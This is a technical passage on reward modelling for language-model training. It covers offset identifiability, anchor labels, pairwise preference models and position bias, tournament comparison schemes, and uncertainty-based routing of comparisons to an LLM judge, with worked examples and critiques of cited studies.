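Absolute ratings are the most direct source of information about the offset. Suppose the offset for a prompt has a prior standard deviation of 3, and a rating measures an answer's score with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the reward differences are already known, one rating reduces the offset's standard deviation to 0.95, and ten reduce it to 0.31. The ratings don't have to use the same scale as the rewards. If a rating is on average a + b · r(x, y), comparing rating differences with reward differences within prompts gives b. The constant a stays unknown, but it doesn't matter because it is the same for every prompt.

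However, raters have offsets too. If one lenient person rates all the answers to a prompt, their leniency looks exactly like a high offset for that prompt. A developer can separate the two by assigning several raters to each prompt and having each rater cover many prompts.

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts, which would join the separate parts of the comparison graph. Joining N prompts takes at least N − 1 links, and the uncertainty in the offsets depends on how those links are arranged. Suppose each link has ten evenly split labels, so that its standard error is 0.63. If the links form a chain through 62,000 prompts, the difference between the offsets at the two ends has a standard error of about 157. If every link instead joins a prompt to the same central answer, the standard error of the difference between any two outer prompts' offsets is 0.89, with the same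 number of labels.

A reward model with shared weights needs far fewer labels that compare answers to different prompts. For example, the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt might have a prior standard deviation of 10. If the feature's value differs by 1 between the two prompts in each comparison, 1,000 evenly split labels reduce that standard deviation to about 0.06. The harder problem is that annotators would have to decide whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a proof is as a proof. They may be much less consistent at this than at comparing two answers to the same request.

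A fixed reference answer for each prompt avoids that question. The developer reports r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), where y_ref is, for example, the answer that a baseline language model gives. This is a reward difference, so preference data identify it, and its uncertainty in the Bayesian head is

√((z − z_ref)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z_ref)).

The reference answer has to respond to the same prompt as the answer being scored. Subtracting one fixed feature vector from every answer's features would remove the network's bias, but not the effect of features that depend only on the prompt, such as its length.

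A reference also gives a threshold a clear meaning. Keeping answers that score at least 1 above the reference means keeping those that the model predicts people would prefer to the baseline's answer at least 73 per cent of the time. A weak answer can still pass on a prompt where the baseline does badly, because the score is only relative to the baseline's answer. Uncertainty about the reference also affects the error bar of every other answer, so it helps to choose a reference that resembles many answers in the training data.

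### Two anchors for a mean and a variance

When a model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, comparisons determine neither the offset nor the scale of its predictions. Fang and colleagues prove this in their work on anchors, using one added constant and one multiplier for the whole dataset. But if annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, then by the same algebra both the constant and the multiplier can vary from prompt to prompt.

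Their remedy is to ask whether an individual answer passes a low threshold t1 and a high threshold t2, which amounts to grading it poor, acceptable or good. Suppose the reward for an answer varies between people with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that it passes threshold t is Φ((m − t)/s). Write q1 and q2 for the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and let a1 = Φ⁻¹(q1) and a2 = Φ⁻¹(q2). Then

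m − t1 = s · a1,

m − t2 = s · a2.

Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

s = (t2 − t1) / (a1 − a2),

m = t1 + s · a1.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer passes the lower 90 per cent of the time and the higher 30 per cent of the time, then a1 is 1.28 and a2 is −0.52. The standard deviation is 2/1.81, or about 1.11, and the mean is about 0.42.

This model needs two thresholds. With only one, multiplying every mean's distance from the threshold and every standard deviation by the same factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A second threshold fixes the scale because this rescaling would change the probability of passing it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model needs only one threshold because its unit is already fixed.

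In training, the anchor labels add a second term to the preference loss that rewards the model for predicting each answer's grade. Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in the mean and the standard deviation then shrink at a rate that depends on the size n of the smaller dataset, so more preference pairs can't make up for too few anchors. The best rate is n^(−α/(2α + d)), where α measures how smooth the true functions are and d is the number of features. With α at 2 and only ten features, cutting the error tenfold would take ten million times as much data. The theorem shows that the anchors work in principle, but it gives little practical assurance for a network with thousands of features.

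The experiments used datasets in which several annotators or judges had compared each pair. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref, anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent, depending on the source of the anchor labels. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored versions scored 56.3 and 58.2 per cent, below the 59.3 per cent of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

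None of the models without anchors received equivalent extra labels, so the additional supervision may explain some or all of the gain. Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Two other results are more direct evidence about the variance. Anchors weakened the strong correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation. In best-of-n sampling, ranking answers by a lower quantile of the predicted reward also led to better choices, as judged by a larger reward model. This suggests that the predicted standard deviation contains useful information.

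To label the anchors, Fang and colleagues scored each answer with either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge, subtracted the average score over the training set, and placed the thresholds at matching low and high percentiles. But Skywork reward models learn from preference pairs, so their scores have arbitrary offsets too. Subtracting one average removes only the part of the offset that is the same for every prompt, and the new model learns the rest from the anchors.

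The predicted variance may also differ from the variance in the theory, where an answer's grade varies because people's rewards for it vary. When a machine scores each answer once, there is only one grade per answer, so the anchor loss teaches the model how hard that grade is to predict from the answer's features rather than how much people disagree about the answer. Grades from several people for each answer would fit the theory better, but they require the kind of absolute judgement that preference data were meant to avoid.

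## How does a pairwise preference model avoid the problem, and what does it cost?

A pairwise preference model predicts the comparison itself, so it has no offset. Enough preference labels determine the log-odds of any comparison that annotators make. But the developer has to run the network many more times and gets no score for a single answer.

### What the classification loss determines

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers with probability q, and the model outputs p for that pair. The average loss over many labels is

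loss = −q log σ(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(p)).

Its slope with respect to p is σ(p) − q. The slope is negative while the predicted probability is below q and positive once it is above, so the loss has exactly one minimum, where σ(p) = q. Solving for p gives

p = log(q / (1 − q)),

which is the log-odds of the true preference. If the first answer wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the best output is log(70/30), or about 0.85. Adding 1 to this output raises the predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.86 and the average loss from 0.61 to 0.70. Adding 1 to both of a pointwise model's scores would change neither.

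Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that a Bradley-Terry model's training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In the example, the divergence is 0 when the output is 0.85 and 0.09 when it is 1.85. The algebra uses only the predicted probabilities, so it applies to pairwise models too. A sufficiently flexible pairwise model can bring the divergence to zero for every pair at once, but a Bradley-Terry model may not be able to, because all its predictions have to come from one set of scores.

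Two networks that reach this minimum give the same output for the pair, even though their weights can be very different. The difference between their outputs for a pair should therefore shrink as the pair receives more labels.

Weighting the loss by preference strength changes what the model's output means. Xu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset that rates the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, and multiplied each pair's loss by that rating. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators slightly prefer the first answer and 30 strongly prefer the second. The output p that minimises the weighted loss is log(70/90), or about −0.25, so the model ranks the second answer higher although most annotators chose the first. The solution is still unique, but σ(p) is no longer the proportion of people who prefer the first answer.

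### Where uniqueness stops

A pair that never appears in the data doesn't contribute to the loss, so every output for it fits equally well. Xu and colleagues therefore claim uniqueness only for pairs that the data-collection process can produce, and only with unlimited labels.

A pairwise model is less constrained than a pointwise one on pairs that annotators never compared. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with D. Under the pointwise Bradley-Terry model, those three comparisons determine all six differences between the four answers. In a pairwise model with a separate output for each pair, they determine three outputs and leave the other three (A with C, A with D, and B with D) unconstrained.

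Labels comparing A and C would determine a pairwise model's output for that pair, so the model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar pair is epistemic in the ordinary sense. By contrast, no number of comparisons within a prompt would determine a pointwise model's offset. Xu and colleagues estimate the pairwise model's uncertainty with a Gaussian-process layer that measures how far a pair is from the training data.

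In practice, the support has no sharp edge, because most pairs get only one label. A network can therefore learn an output of 0.85 only if it treats many pairs as similar and the first answer won about 70 per cent of them. Which pairs it treats as similar depends on the network and its training, so a pairwise model still needs a prior or something equivalent. But labels can correct that prior, at least where annotators can compare the answers.

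This flexibility makes estimates less precise when the Bradley-Terry model is true. In the earlier example of three equally strong items, with 100 comparisons for each pair, the standard error of a difference was 0.163 because comparisons with the third item also provided information. A model with a separate output for each pair can use only the direct comparisons, which give a standard error of 0.2. A real network shares its weights between pairs, so it may recover some of the lost precision.

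### Why training needs both orders

A pairwise model takes the two answers in sequence, so one has to come first. If the chosen answer always comes first, a network that outputs the same constant c for every pair has a loss of log(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.31 when c is 1, 0.0067 when c is 5 and 0.00005 when c is 10. Training can then push the loss towards zero just by raising the bias in the head, without learning anything about the answers. In a pointwise model, this bias cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

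The remedy is to add a swapped copy of each pair with the label flipped. Together, the two copies have the loss

−log σ(p(x, chosen, rejected)) − log σ(−p(x, rejected, chosen)).

The second term has a minus sign because the answer placed first lost, which has probability 1 − σ(p) = σ(−p). A constant output can now reduce one term only by increasing the other. The best constant is 0, which predicts a 50% chance of winning for each answer and gives a loss of 0.69 per copy.

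Xu and colleagues also add swapped copies, but the loss they print for a swapped copy is −log σ(p(x, chosen, rejected)). This restores the original order of the answers, so both copies contribute the same term. The network would never be trained on a pair with the rejected answer first, and a large constant output would still minimise the loss. The printed formula matches the correct one only if the model is antisymmetric, meaning p(x, y2, y1) = −p(x, y1, y2). Their architecture doesn't guarantee this, and they impose it only after training.

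This is probably a notation error. Their text describes ordinary classification with flipped labels, and their model predicted about 79 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, which would be surprising if training had rewarded a constant output. Only their released code can show which loss they used.

### Position bias

Training on both orders discourages a preference for the first position but doesn't remove it entirely. For any two answers, the model's outputs split into two parts:

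preference part = (p(x, y1, y2) − p(x, y2, y1)) / 2,

position part = (p(x, y1, y2) + p(x, y2, y1)) / 2.

Suppose the output is 0.5 when A comes first and 0.3 when B comes first. Both outputs are positive, so whichever answer comes first wins. The preference part is 0.1 in favour of A, and the position part is 0.4 in favour of the first answer.

The position part, like the offset, contains no information about which answer is better, but preference labels do constrain it. If the data contain both orders, the loss is lowest when the position part is zero, so position bias is an ordinary error that better training can reduce.

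Averaging the outputs from both orders, with the sign of one flipped, leaves only the preference part. Xu and colleagues do this for every pair, and also average the two uncertainty estimates. Running both orders doubles the number of runs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the extra runs when training software-engineering agents by choosing the order at random for each comparison. Position bias then becomes noise that averages out over many comparisons, but it can still decide a single close one, as it would for A and B.

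### From pairs to advantages

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, but a pairwise model outputs one for each pair. RLOO, the leave-one-out method, closes this gap with a simple rearrangement. For K answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer i is

r_i − (average of the other K − 1 scores) = (average of r_i − r_j over the other answers j).

The right side contains only reward differences, so Xu and colleagues replace each difference with the pairwise model's output. They note that the same substitution works for GRPO.

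Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. The advantages are

A: (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5,

B: (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0,

C: (−2 − 1) / 2 = −1.5.

A pointwise model with scores of 1, 0 and −1 would give the same advantages. Averaging over pairs therefore recovers a score for each answer, relative to the group's mean.

Suppose the preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. Every answer wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all three advantages are zero. The language model therefore learns nothing from these comparisons, even though the pairwise model predicts each one correctly.

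Most sets of outputs mix the two patterns. If A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by only 1, the advantages are again 1.5, 0 and −1.5. These outputs are the differences from the first example (1, 1 and 2) plus a cycle of size 1, which adds 1 to A's margin over B, B's margin over C and C's margin over A. Averaging keeps the part that a single scale can represent and removes the cycle.

The uncertainty in an averaged advantage also depends on whether the errors in the pairwise outputs are correlated. With four answers, A's advantage is the average of three outputs. If each has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the errors are independent, the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.35. If the model misjudges A in the same way in every comparison, the standard deviation is 0.6. Separate error bars on the pairs don't show which case applies. As with score differences, the remedy for an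 ensemble is to calculate the advantages within each model before measuring their spread across models.

### What a pairwise model gains when Bradley-Terry is false

A pairwise model's ability to represent cycles is useful even if advantages discard them, because a pointwise model can turn a cycle into a false ranking.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits the preferences, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores that best fit the pairs in the data, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 73 per cent prefer B to C and 73 per cent prefer C to A. If annotators label all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry scores are equal. If they label A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A, the best scores put A about 0.74 above B and B about 0.74 above C. The model then predicts that 81 per cent of people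 prefer A to C, when only 27 per cent do. This false ranking comes from labelling some pairs more often than others. With enough labels for every pair, a pairwise model would predict all three preferences correctly and give each answer an advantage of zero.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they aren't cyclic. If 73 per cent of people prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the model implies that 88 per cent prefer A to C. If the real figure is, say, 78 per cent, the ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores gives all three probabilities. A pairwise model can fit them, which matters when a developer uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a comparison is too close to trust.

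Bradley-Terry predictions are also fragile when preferences are strong, because two probabilities determine a third. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which 99 per cent prefer A to C and 2 per cent prefer C to B. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that 67 per cent prefer A to B. If training puts the first figure at 98.01 per cent instead, the prediction for A over B falls to 50 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it rises to 99.5 per cent. (The paper prints 96 per cent, but its formula gives 99.5.) A pairwise model can learn about A and B from labels for that pair and similar ones, so a small error about C need not affect its prediction for A over B. Without such labels, it is not guaranteed to do better than Bradley-Terry.

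The Bradley-Terry model also holds for datasets built in one common way. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the strong source's probability of writing it divided by the weak source's. If the strong source writes A 30 per cent of the time and the weak source 10 per cent, A scores log 3, or 1.10. If they write B 20 and 40 per cent of the time, B scores −0.69. The difference of 1.79 gives a probability of 0.86 that A is the chosen answer in a pair containing both. Such data contain no cycles, so a pairwise model has nothing extra to represent. But the scores describe which source an answer probably came from, which may not match what people prefer.

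Cycles can also make training unstable. Suppose the language model mostly writes answers like B. Answers like A beat them, so training makes A more likely. Once A is common, C wins most of its comparisons, and so on around the cycle. Xu and colleagues relate their loss to Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, but they keep the ordinary reinforcement learning objective and use the pairwise model only to estimate advantages. How much the instability matters depends on how often people's preferences about real answers form cycles.

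### The number of comparisons

A pointwise model scores K answers in K runs. A pairwise model that compares every pair in both orders needs K(K − 1).

| Answers per prompt | Pointwise runs | Pairs | Pairwise runs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Each pairwise run is also longer, because its input contains two answers. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 500, scoring 16 answers takes 11,200 tokens with a pointwise model and 288,000 with a pairwise one, about 26 times as many. With four answers, the ratio is about 5.

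Xu and colleagues generated four answers per prompt, citing limited resources. A batch of 256 prompts gave them 1,536 pairs, or 3,072 runs with each pair in both orders, compared with 1,024 runs for a pointwise model. This is manageable for a model that outputs a single number, because each run takes about as much compute as generating one token, according to their conference poster. An LLM judge often writes more than a thousand tokens before its verdict, so comparing every pair quickly takes too much compute.

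### No absolute score

A developer can't use a pairwise model to find out whether the best of 16 answers is any good. If all 16 answers to a medical question are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets the highest advantage. A pairwise model also can't compare answers to different prompts, because its input contains only one prompt.

Training with RLOO or GRPO loses nothing, since both methods use only reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Filtering and monitoring lose less than they appear to, because preference data alone don't make pointwise scores comparable between prompts either.

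Some recent systems add absolute information to the pairs. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains language models to handle private information appropriately, uses a generative reward model, which writes text before giving its verdict. The model labels each answer as leaking private information or not, and also rates the pair on a scale from −2 to 2. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* first checks whether each of the agent's attempts worked, then compares only attempts with the same result. The judge compares failures on progress and successes on how clean the agent's behaviour was. This also requires fewer comparisons. If 16 attempts split into eight successes and eight failures, there are 56 pairs to compare instead of 120.

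### How recent systems reduce the cost

Some developers still use reward models that score every pair of answers in a group, as in PrivacyAlign and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* cites the need for a high-quality training signal. Its judge is based on Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a smaller NVIDIA model, uses a judge of the same kind but arranges the 16 answers to each prompt in a circle. The judge compares each answer only with the next one, which reduces the comparisons per prompt from 120 to 16. For a batch of 128 prompts, judge calls fall from 15,360 to 2,048. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so a constant position bias cancels.

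The judge gives each answer in a pair a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the answer's reward is the average from its two comparisons. If two scores tie, a separate ranking from 1 to 6 breaks the tie. This can put tied answers further apart than answers with different scores. For example, two answers that both score 4, with a ranking of 2 in favour of the first, end up with 5.5 and 2.5. That gap of 3 is larger than the gap of 1 between answers scored 4 and 3.

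*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) evaluates two methods: comparing every pair of answers, and picking one answer at random as a pivot and comparing the others only with that one. The pivot method needs fewer runs, 30 for 16 answers when each pair is run in both orders. If the model outputs score differences, the pivot acts like the reference item in a classical Bradley-Terry analysis, and its quality cancels when answers in the group are compared with each other.

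The saving makes each estimated difference less precise. Suppose every comparison measures a reward difference with an independent error of variance v, and the developer fits the scores to all the comparisons by least squares.

| Method, 16 answers | Comparisons | Variance of an estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 0.125v |
| Circle | 16 | 0.94v for neighbours, 4v for opposite answers |
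| One pivot | 15 | v between the pivot and another answer, 2v between two others |

For the score difference between two answers other than the pivot, comparing all pairs gives a variance 16 times lower than comparing each answer only with the pivot, but it takes eight times as many comparisons. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a model that overrates an answer in one comparison is likely to overrate it in others, and more comparisons won't correct that.

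Tournaments concentrate comparisons where they are most useful. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five tournament formats for training agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. They used pairs because of noise in pointwise scores, not because of the offset. As a language model improves, its answers to a prompt become similar, and an LLM judge that scores them one at a time puts them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's random errors are then about as large as the real differences, and GRPO amplifies the errors when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

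Zhang and colleagues prefer a format that starts with an anchor, the answer that the language model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The judge compares every other answer with the anchor, in both orders. This produces a rough ranking but separates similar answers poorly, because the judge never compares them directly. The answers then enter a knockout tournament, which pairs the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked so that good answers don't eliminate each other early. For 16 answers, the two stages take about 30 matches. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting advantages are nearly as accurate as those from comparing all pairs. They treat the all-pairs ranking as correct when measuring accuracy, so this result doesn't test whether the judge is right.

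The savings are smaller for smaller groups. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses 21 judge calls per query instead of the 28 needed for all pairs, which reduced training time from 88.6 hours to 67.8. The final score also rose from 46.25 to 52.28. Fewer comparisons alone can't explain that rise, so the way the tournament turns results into rewards probably matters too. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares every pair in groups of fewer than five and uses a Swiss-style tournament, which has no eliminations, for larger groups.

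If the aim is only to pick one good answer, a knockout tournament can be enough. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a model that always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one, but whose other comparisons may be wrong or cyclic. Choosing the answer with the most wins then always gives an acceptable one. With 4 acceptable answers out of 16, each of them beats all 12 unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable answer can win at most 11 comparisons. A knockout has the same guarantee with only 15 comparisons, because only another acceptable answer can eliminate an acceptable one. But a single wrong comparison can eliminate the only acceptable answer, and reinforcement learning needs an advantage for every answer, including those that lose in the first round.

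Incomplete schedules also make win rates misleading, because an answer can do well by facing weak opponents. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) corrects for opponents' strength by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. It chooses an opponent for each answer as soon as the language model finishes writing it, so judging doesn't have to wait for the slowest answers. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of answers.

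This brings back the assumption that a single scale explains all the results, which a pairwise model was able to drop. The free constant in the new scores cancels within the group, but the scores can rank two answers that were never compared only under that assumption. Comparing every answer with a single pivot relies on the same assumption. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, choosing A as the pivot puts C first and B last, while choosing B puts A first and C last. Comparing all three pairs would show that the answers are tied.

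*IRPM* (2026) avoids the extra calls needed for pairwise comparisons by training a generative judge to score one answer at a time, so scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls. Training compares a group of scores for chosen answers with a group for rejected answers. If the training signal depends only on which group scores higher, adding the same amount to every score leaves the signal unchanged, so the offset is again unidentified within the limits of the scoring scale.

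## How well do the uncertainty estimates work in experiments?

In experiments, uncertainty estimates detect reward model errors better than chance, but they miss many. The experiments don't show whether pairwise models give better estimates than pointwise ones, because Xu and colleagues measured uncertainty only for a pairwise model and *RewardUQ* only for pointwise ones.

### An uncertainty layer for pairs

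Xu and colleagues measure a pair's distance from the training data with a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP needs one network and one run per input, whereas an ensemble needs several networks and Monte Carlo dropout needs several runs.

The method starts from the hidden state h, the network's vector of 4,096 numbers at the last token. Distances between hidden states are informative only if the network gives different pairs clearly different hidden states. A classifier can map a familiar pair and an unfamiliar one to almost the same h, and then no later calculation can distinguish them.

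Spectral normalisation makes this less likely by capping how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Each block of the network adds a correction to its input. If two inputs are 1 apart and their corrections are at most 0.9 apart, the outputs are at least 0.1 apart, so the block can't merge them. Xu and colleagues apply a cap of 1 to only a linear layer in the last block, so this guarantee doesn't cover their whole network.

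The next step turns h into random features:

φ(h) = √(2/4,096) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b contain random numbers that training never changes, and the cosine applies to each entry. The dot product of two such feature vectors is roughly e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the hidden states. It is about 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so only pairs with nearby hidden states have similar features. The logit (the log-odds before any adjustment for uncertainty) is a weighted sum of the features, g = w · φ(h). Training adjusts w and the rest of the network with the usual classification loss.

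After two passes through the training data, Xu and colleagues freeze the network and make one more pass to build

C⁻¹ = 0.001 · I + Σ q(1 − q) φφᵀ,

where the sum covers the training pairs and q is the predicted probability for each. C is the posterior covariance of w. The Bayesian linear head uses almost the same formula, but with the difference between two answers' features instead of the features of a pair. The uncertainty and the final output are then

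u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀCφ),

p = g / u.

Suppose 100 training pairs share one feature vector of length 1, and the model gives even odds for each. They add 25 to C⁻¹ in that direction, so the variance of the logit is about 0.04 and u is 1.18. With 40 such pairs, u is 1.41, and with none it is about 100. Dividing the logit by u moves the prediction towards even odds. A logit of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.78 when u is 1.2 and 0.74 when u is 1.45.

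On both benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, about 98 per cent of pairs had a u below 1.45. By the formula, the logit for each of these pairs has a standard deviation of at most 0.33, which is small for pairs that the model often gets wrong. So u is more useful for ranking pairs than as an error bar. Replacing the multiplier of 10 with another positive number would change every u but hardly change their order, and the order determines which pairs go to the judge when the number of calls is fixed.

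### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

The preference model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on 6,766 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with an ordinary linear head. That version scored 87.7 per cent on RewardBench, against 87.3 for the model with the uncertainty layer, so the layer reduced accuracy only slightly.

When u is above a threshold, the router sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which acts as the judge. The judge receives a list of six criteria, including correctness, verbosity and safety, and outputs whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. For comparison, a random router sends the same number of pairs to the same judge.

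The tests used RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder set of 11,943 comparisons. RM-Bench has three good and three bad answers in different styles for each of its 1,327 prompts, so a model that rewards style over content does badly.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertainty routing | Accuracy, random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
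| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5 per cent of pairs to the judge gives 86 per cent of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 per cent gives 69 per cent of the improvement. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but uncertainty routing still does better than random routing when both take the same time. On RewardBench, uncertainty routing reached 90.6 per cent in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1 per cent in 541 seconds for random routing.

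The link between uncertainty and error is real but weak. The conference poster by Xu and colleagues reports rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. Because each prediction is either right or wrong, even an estimate that gave every wrong prediction higher uncertainty than every right one would not reach −1. At the model's accuracy on each benchmark, it would reach only about −0.6 on RewardBench and −0.8 on RM-Bench. The reported correlations mean that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one about two times in three.

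Uncertainty routing did worse on some subsets than its average results suggest. On RewardBench's safety pairs, random routing beat it at the largest budget, 91.6 per cent to 90.0, so the preference model was apparently confident about many of its safety errors. On RM-Bench, the router did worst on the hard comparisons, where the bad answer has the more attractive style. At the largest budget, it gained only 60 per cent of the possible improvement on these, compared with 94 per cent on the easy ones. The preference model scored 44.9 per cent on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. If the model learned to favour a style from its training data, it can be wrong about pairs that resemble that data, and measuring their distance from the data won't reveal the error.

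Some of the router's success may come from in effect routing by subject. On RM-Bench, the preference model alone got 59.5 per cent of the maths pairs and 54.2 per cent of the code pairs right, while the judge got 95.7 and 87.8 per cent. If maths and code make up 57 per cent of all pairs, a router that sent the judge a random 77 per cent of the maths and code pairs, and no others, would make as many calls as the uncertainty router. It would average about 81.5 per cent, compared with 81.9 for the uncertainty router. Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs from each subject they sent to the judge, so their results can't rule this out. A router based on subject would be a tougher baseline than a random one.

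Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so these accuracies describe an older generation of models. The possible gain depends on the gap between the reward model and the judge, and the savings depend on the judge's price. The gap and the price can both change quickly. According to the poster, even in 2025 the much smaller reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 per cent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, close to DeepSeek-R1's 78.9.

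### Training a language model with the router

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, with RLOO on 19,456 prompts. Four answers to each prompt gave 116,736 pairs. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4.

| Routing | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | Confidence interval |
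|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 26.2 to 29.7 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.0 to 28.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.5 to 30.6 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.5 to 30.3 |
| Uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 27.6 to 31.7 |

The starting model won 24.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from training with the preference model alone. At the largest budget, uncertainty routing beat random routing by 1.3 points, but the intervals overlap widely. Uncertainty routing was also ahead at every budget on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 0.5 to 1.2 points after correcting for answer length. On MT-Bench, a third test, random routing was ahead at the smallest budget. The direction is fairly consistent, but Xu and colleagues report only one trained model per setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with the random seed.

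Random routing at the smallest budget gave a lower win rate than no routing, even though it replaced some of the preference model's outputs with verdicts from a more accurate judge. This could be chance, or it could come from how the router combines the two sources. The router converts the judge's verdict to a reward difference of −2, 0 or 2, however close the comparison was. If the preference model gives a difference of 0.3 and the judge picks the same answer, the difference becomes 2, and the pair counts almost seven times as much in the advantages.

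### A benchmark for pointwise methods

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in pointwise models: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The base models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the LoRA and dropout methods are used only up to 4 billion because they need more computation. Each method is trained on three preference datasets, and the final test is on RewardBench.

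The study counts two kinds of confident prediction, meaning predictions where the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Confident correct predictions are useful, for example as reliable training data. Confident errors are harmful, because nothing warns the developer about them. The study combines the two into one score. If a is the model's accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that are confident and correct, and confident and wrong, then

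score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Suppose a model is right about 80 per cent of pairs, and is confident about 60 per cent of its correct predictions and 20 per cent of its errors. Then CT is 0.48, CF is 0.04 and the score is 0.46. With zero-width error bars, the same model would be confident about everything and score 0.40. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and zero-width error bars would score 0.62. Higher accuracy therefore raises the score a lot, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimates are good. The study partly guards against this when choosing settings by first rejecting models with poorly calibrated predictions or bounds.

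Very wide error bars, including those inflated by the offset, also score badly. If no prediction is confident, the score is zero.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Calibration differed less between methods, and the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was typically below 0.1. The score improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

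The starting model mattered most. Methods that freeze the language model and train only a head did much better when the base was a Skywork reward model, which had already learned from preference pairs. When the base was a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which also train the network beneath the head. A general-purpose model's features may not clearly separate good answers from bad ones, and training only a head can't change those features.

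This advice is useful, but it concerns accuracy at least as much as uncertainty. A Skywork base has already been trained on hundreds of times more preference data than UltraFeedback contains. The error bars reflect only what the new head learned, and leave out both that earlier data and any uncertainty about the features it produced.

The interval widths aren't directly comparable between methods either. The ensembles and dropout use two standard deviations on each side of a score, while the Bayesian head uses half of one, which covers only 38 per cent of a normal distribution. *RewardUQ* doesn't explain the choice. One possible reason is that the Bayesian head's single-score error bars include uncertainty about features shared by both answers, which would make wider intervals overlap too often. Building the bounds from reward differences would test that explanation.

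### Earlier ensemble experiments

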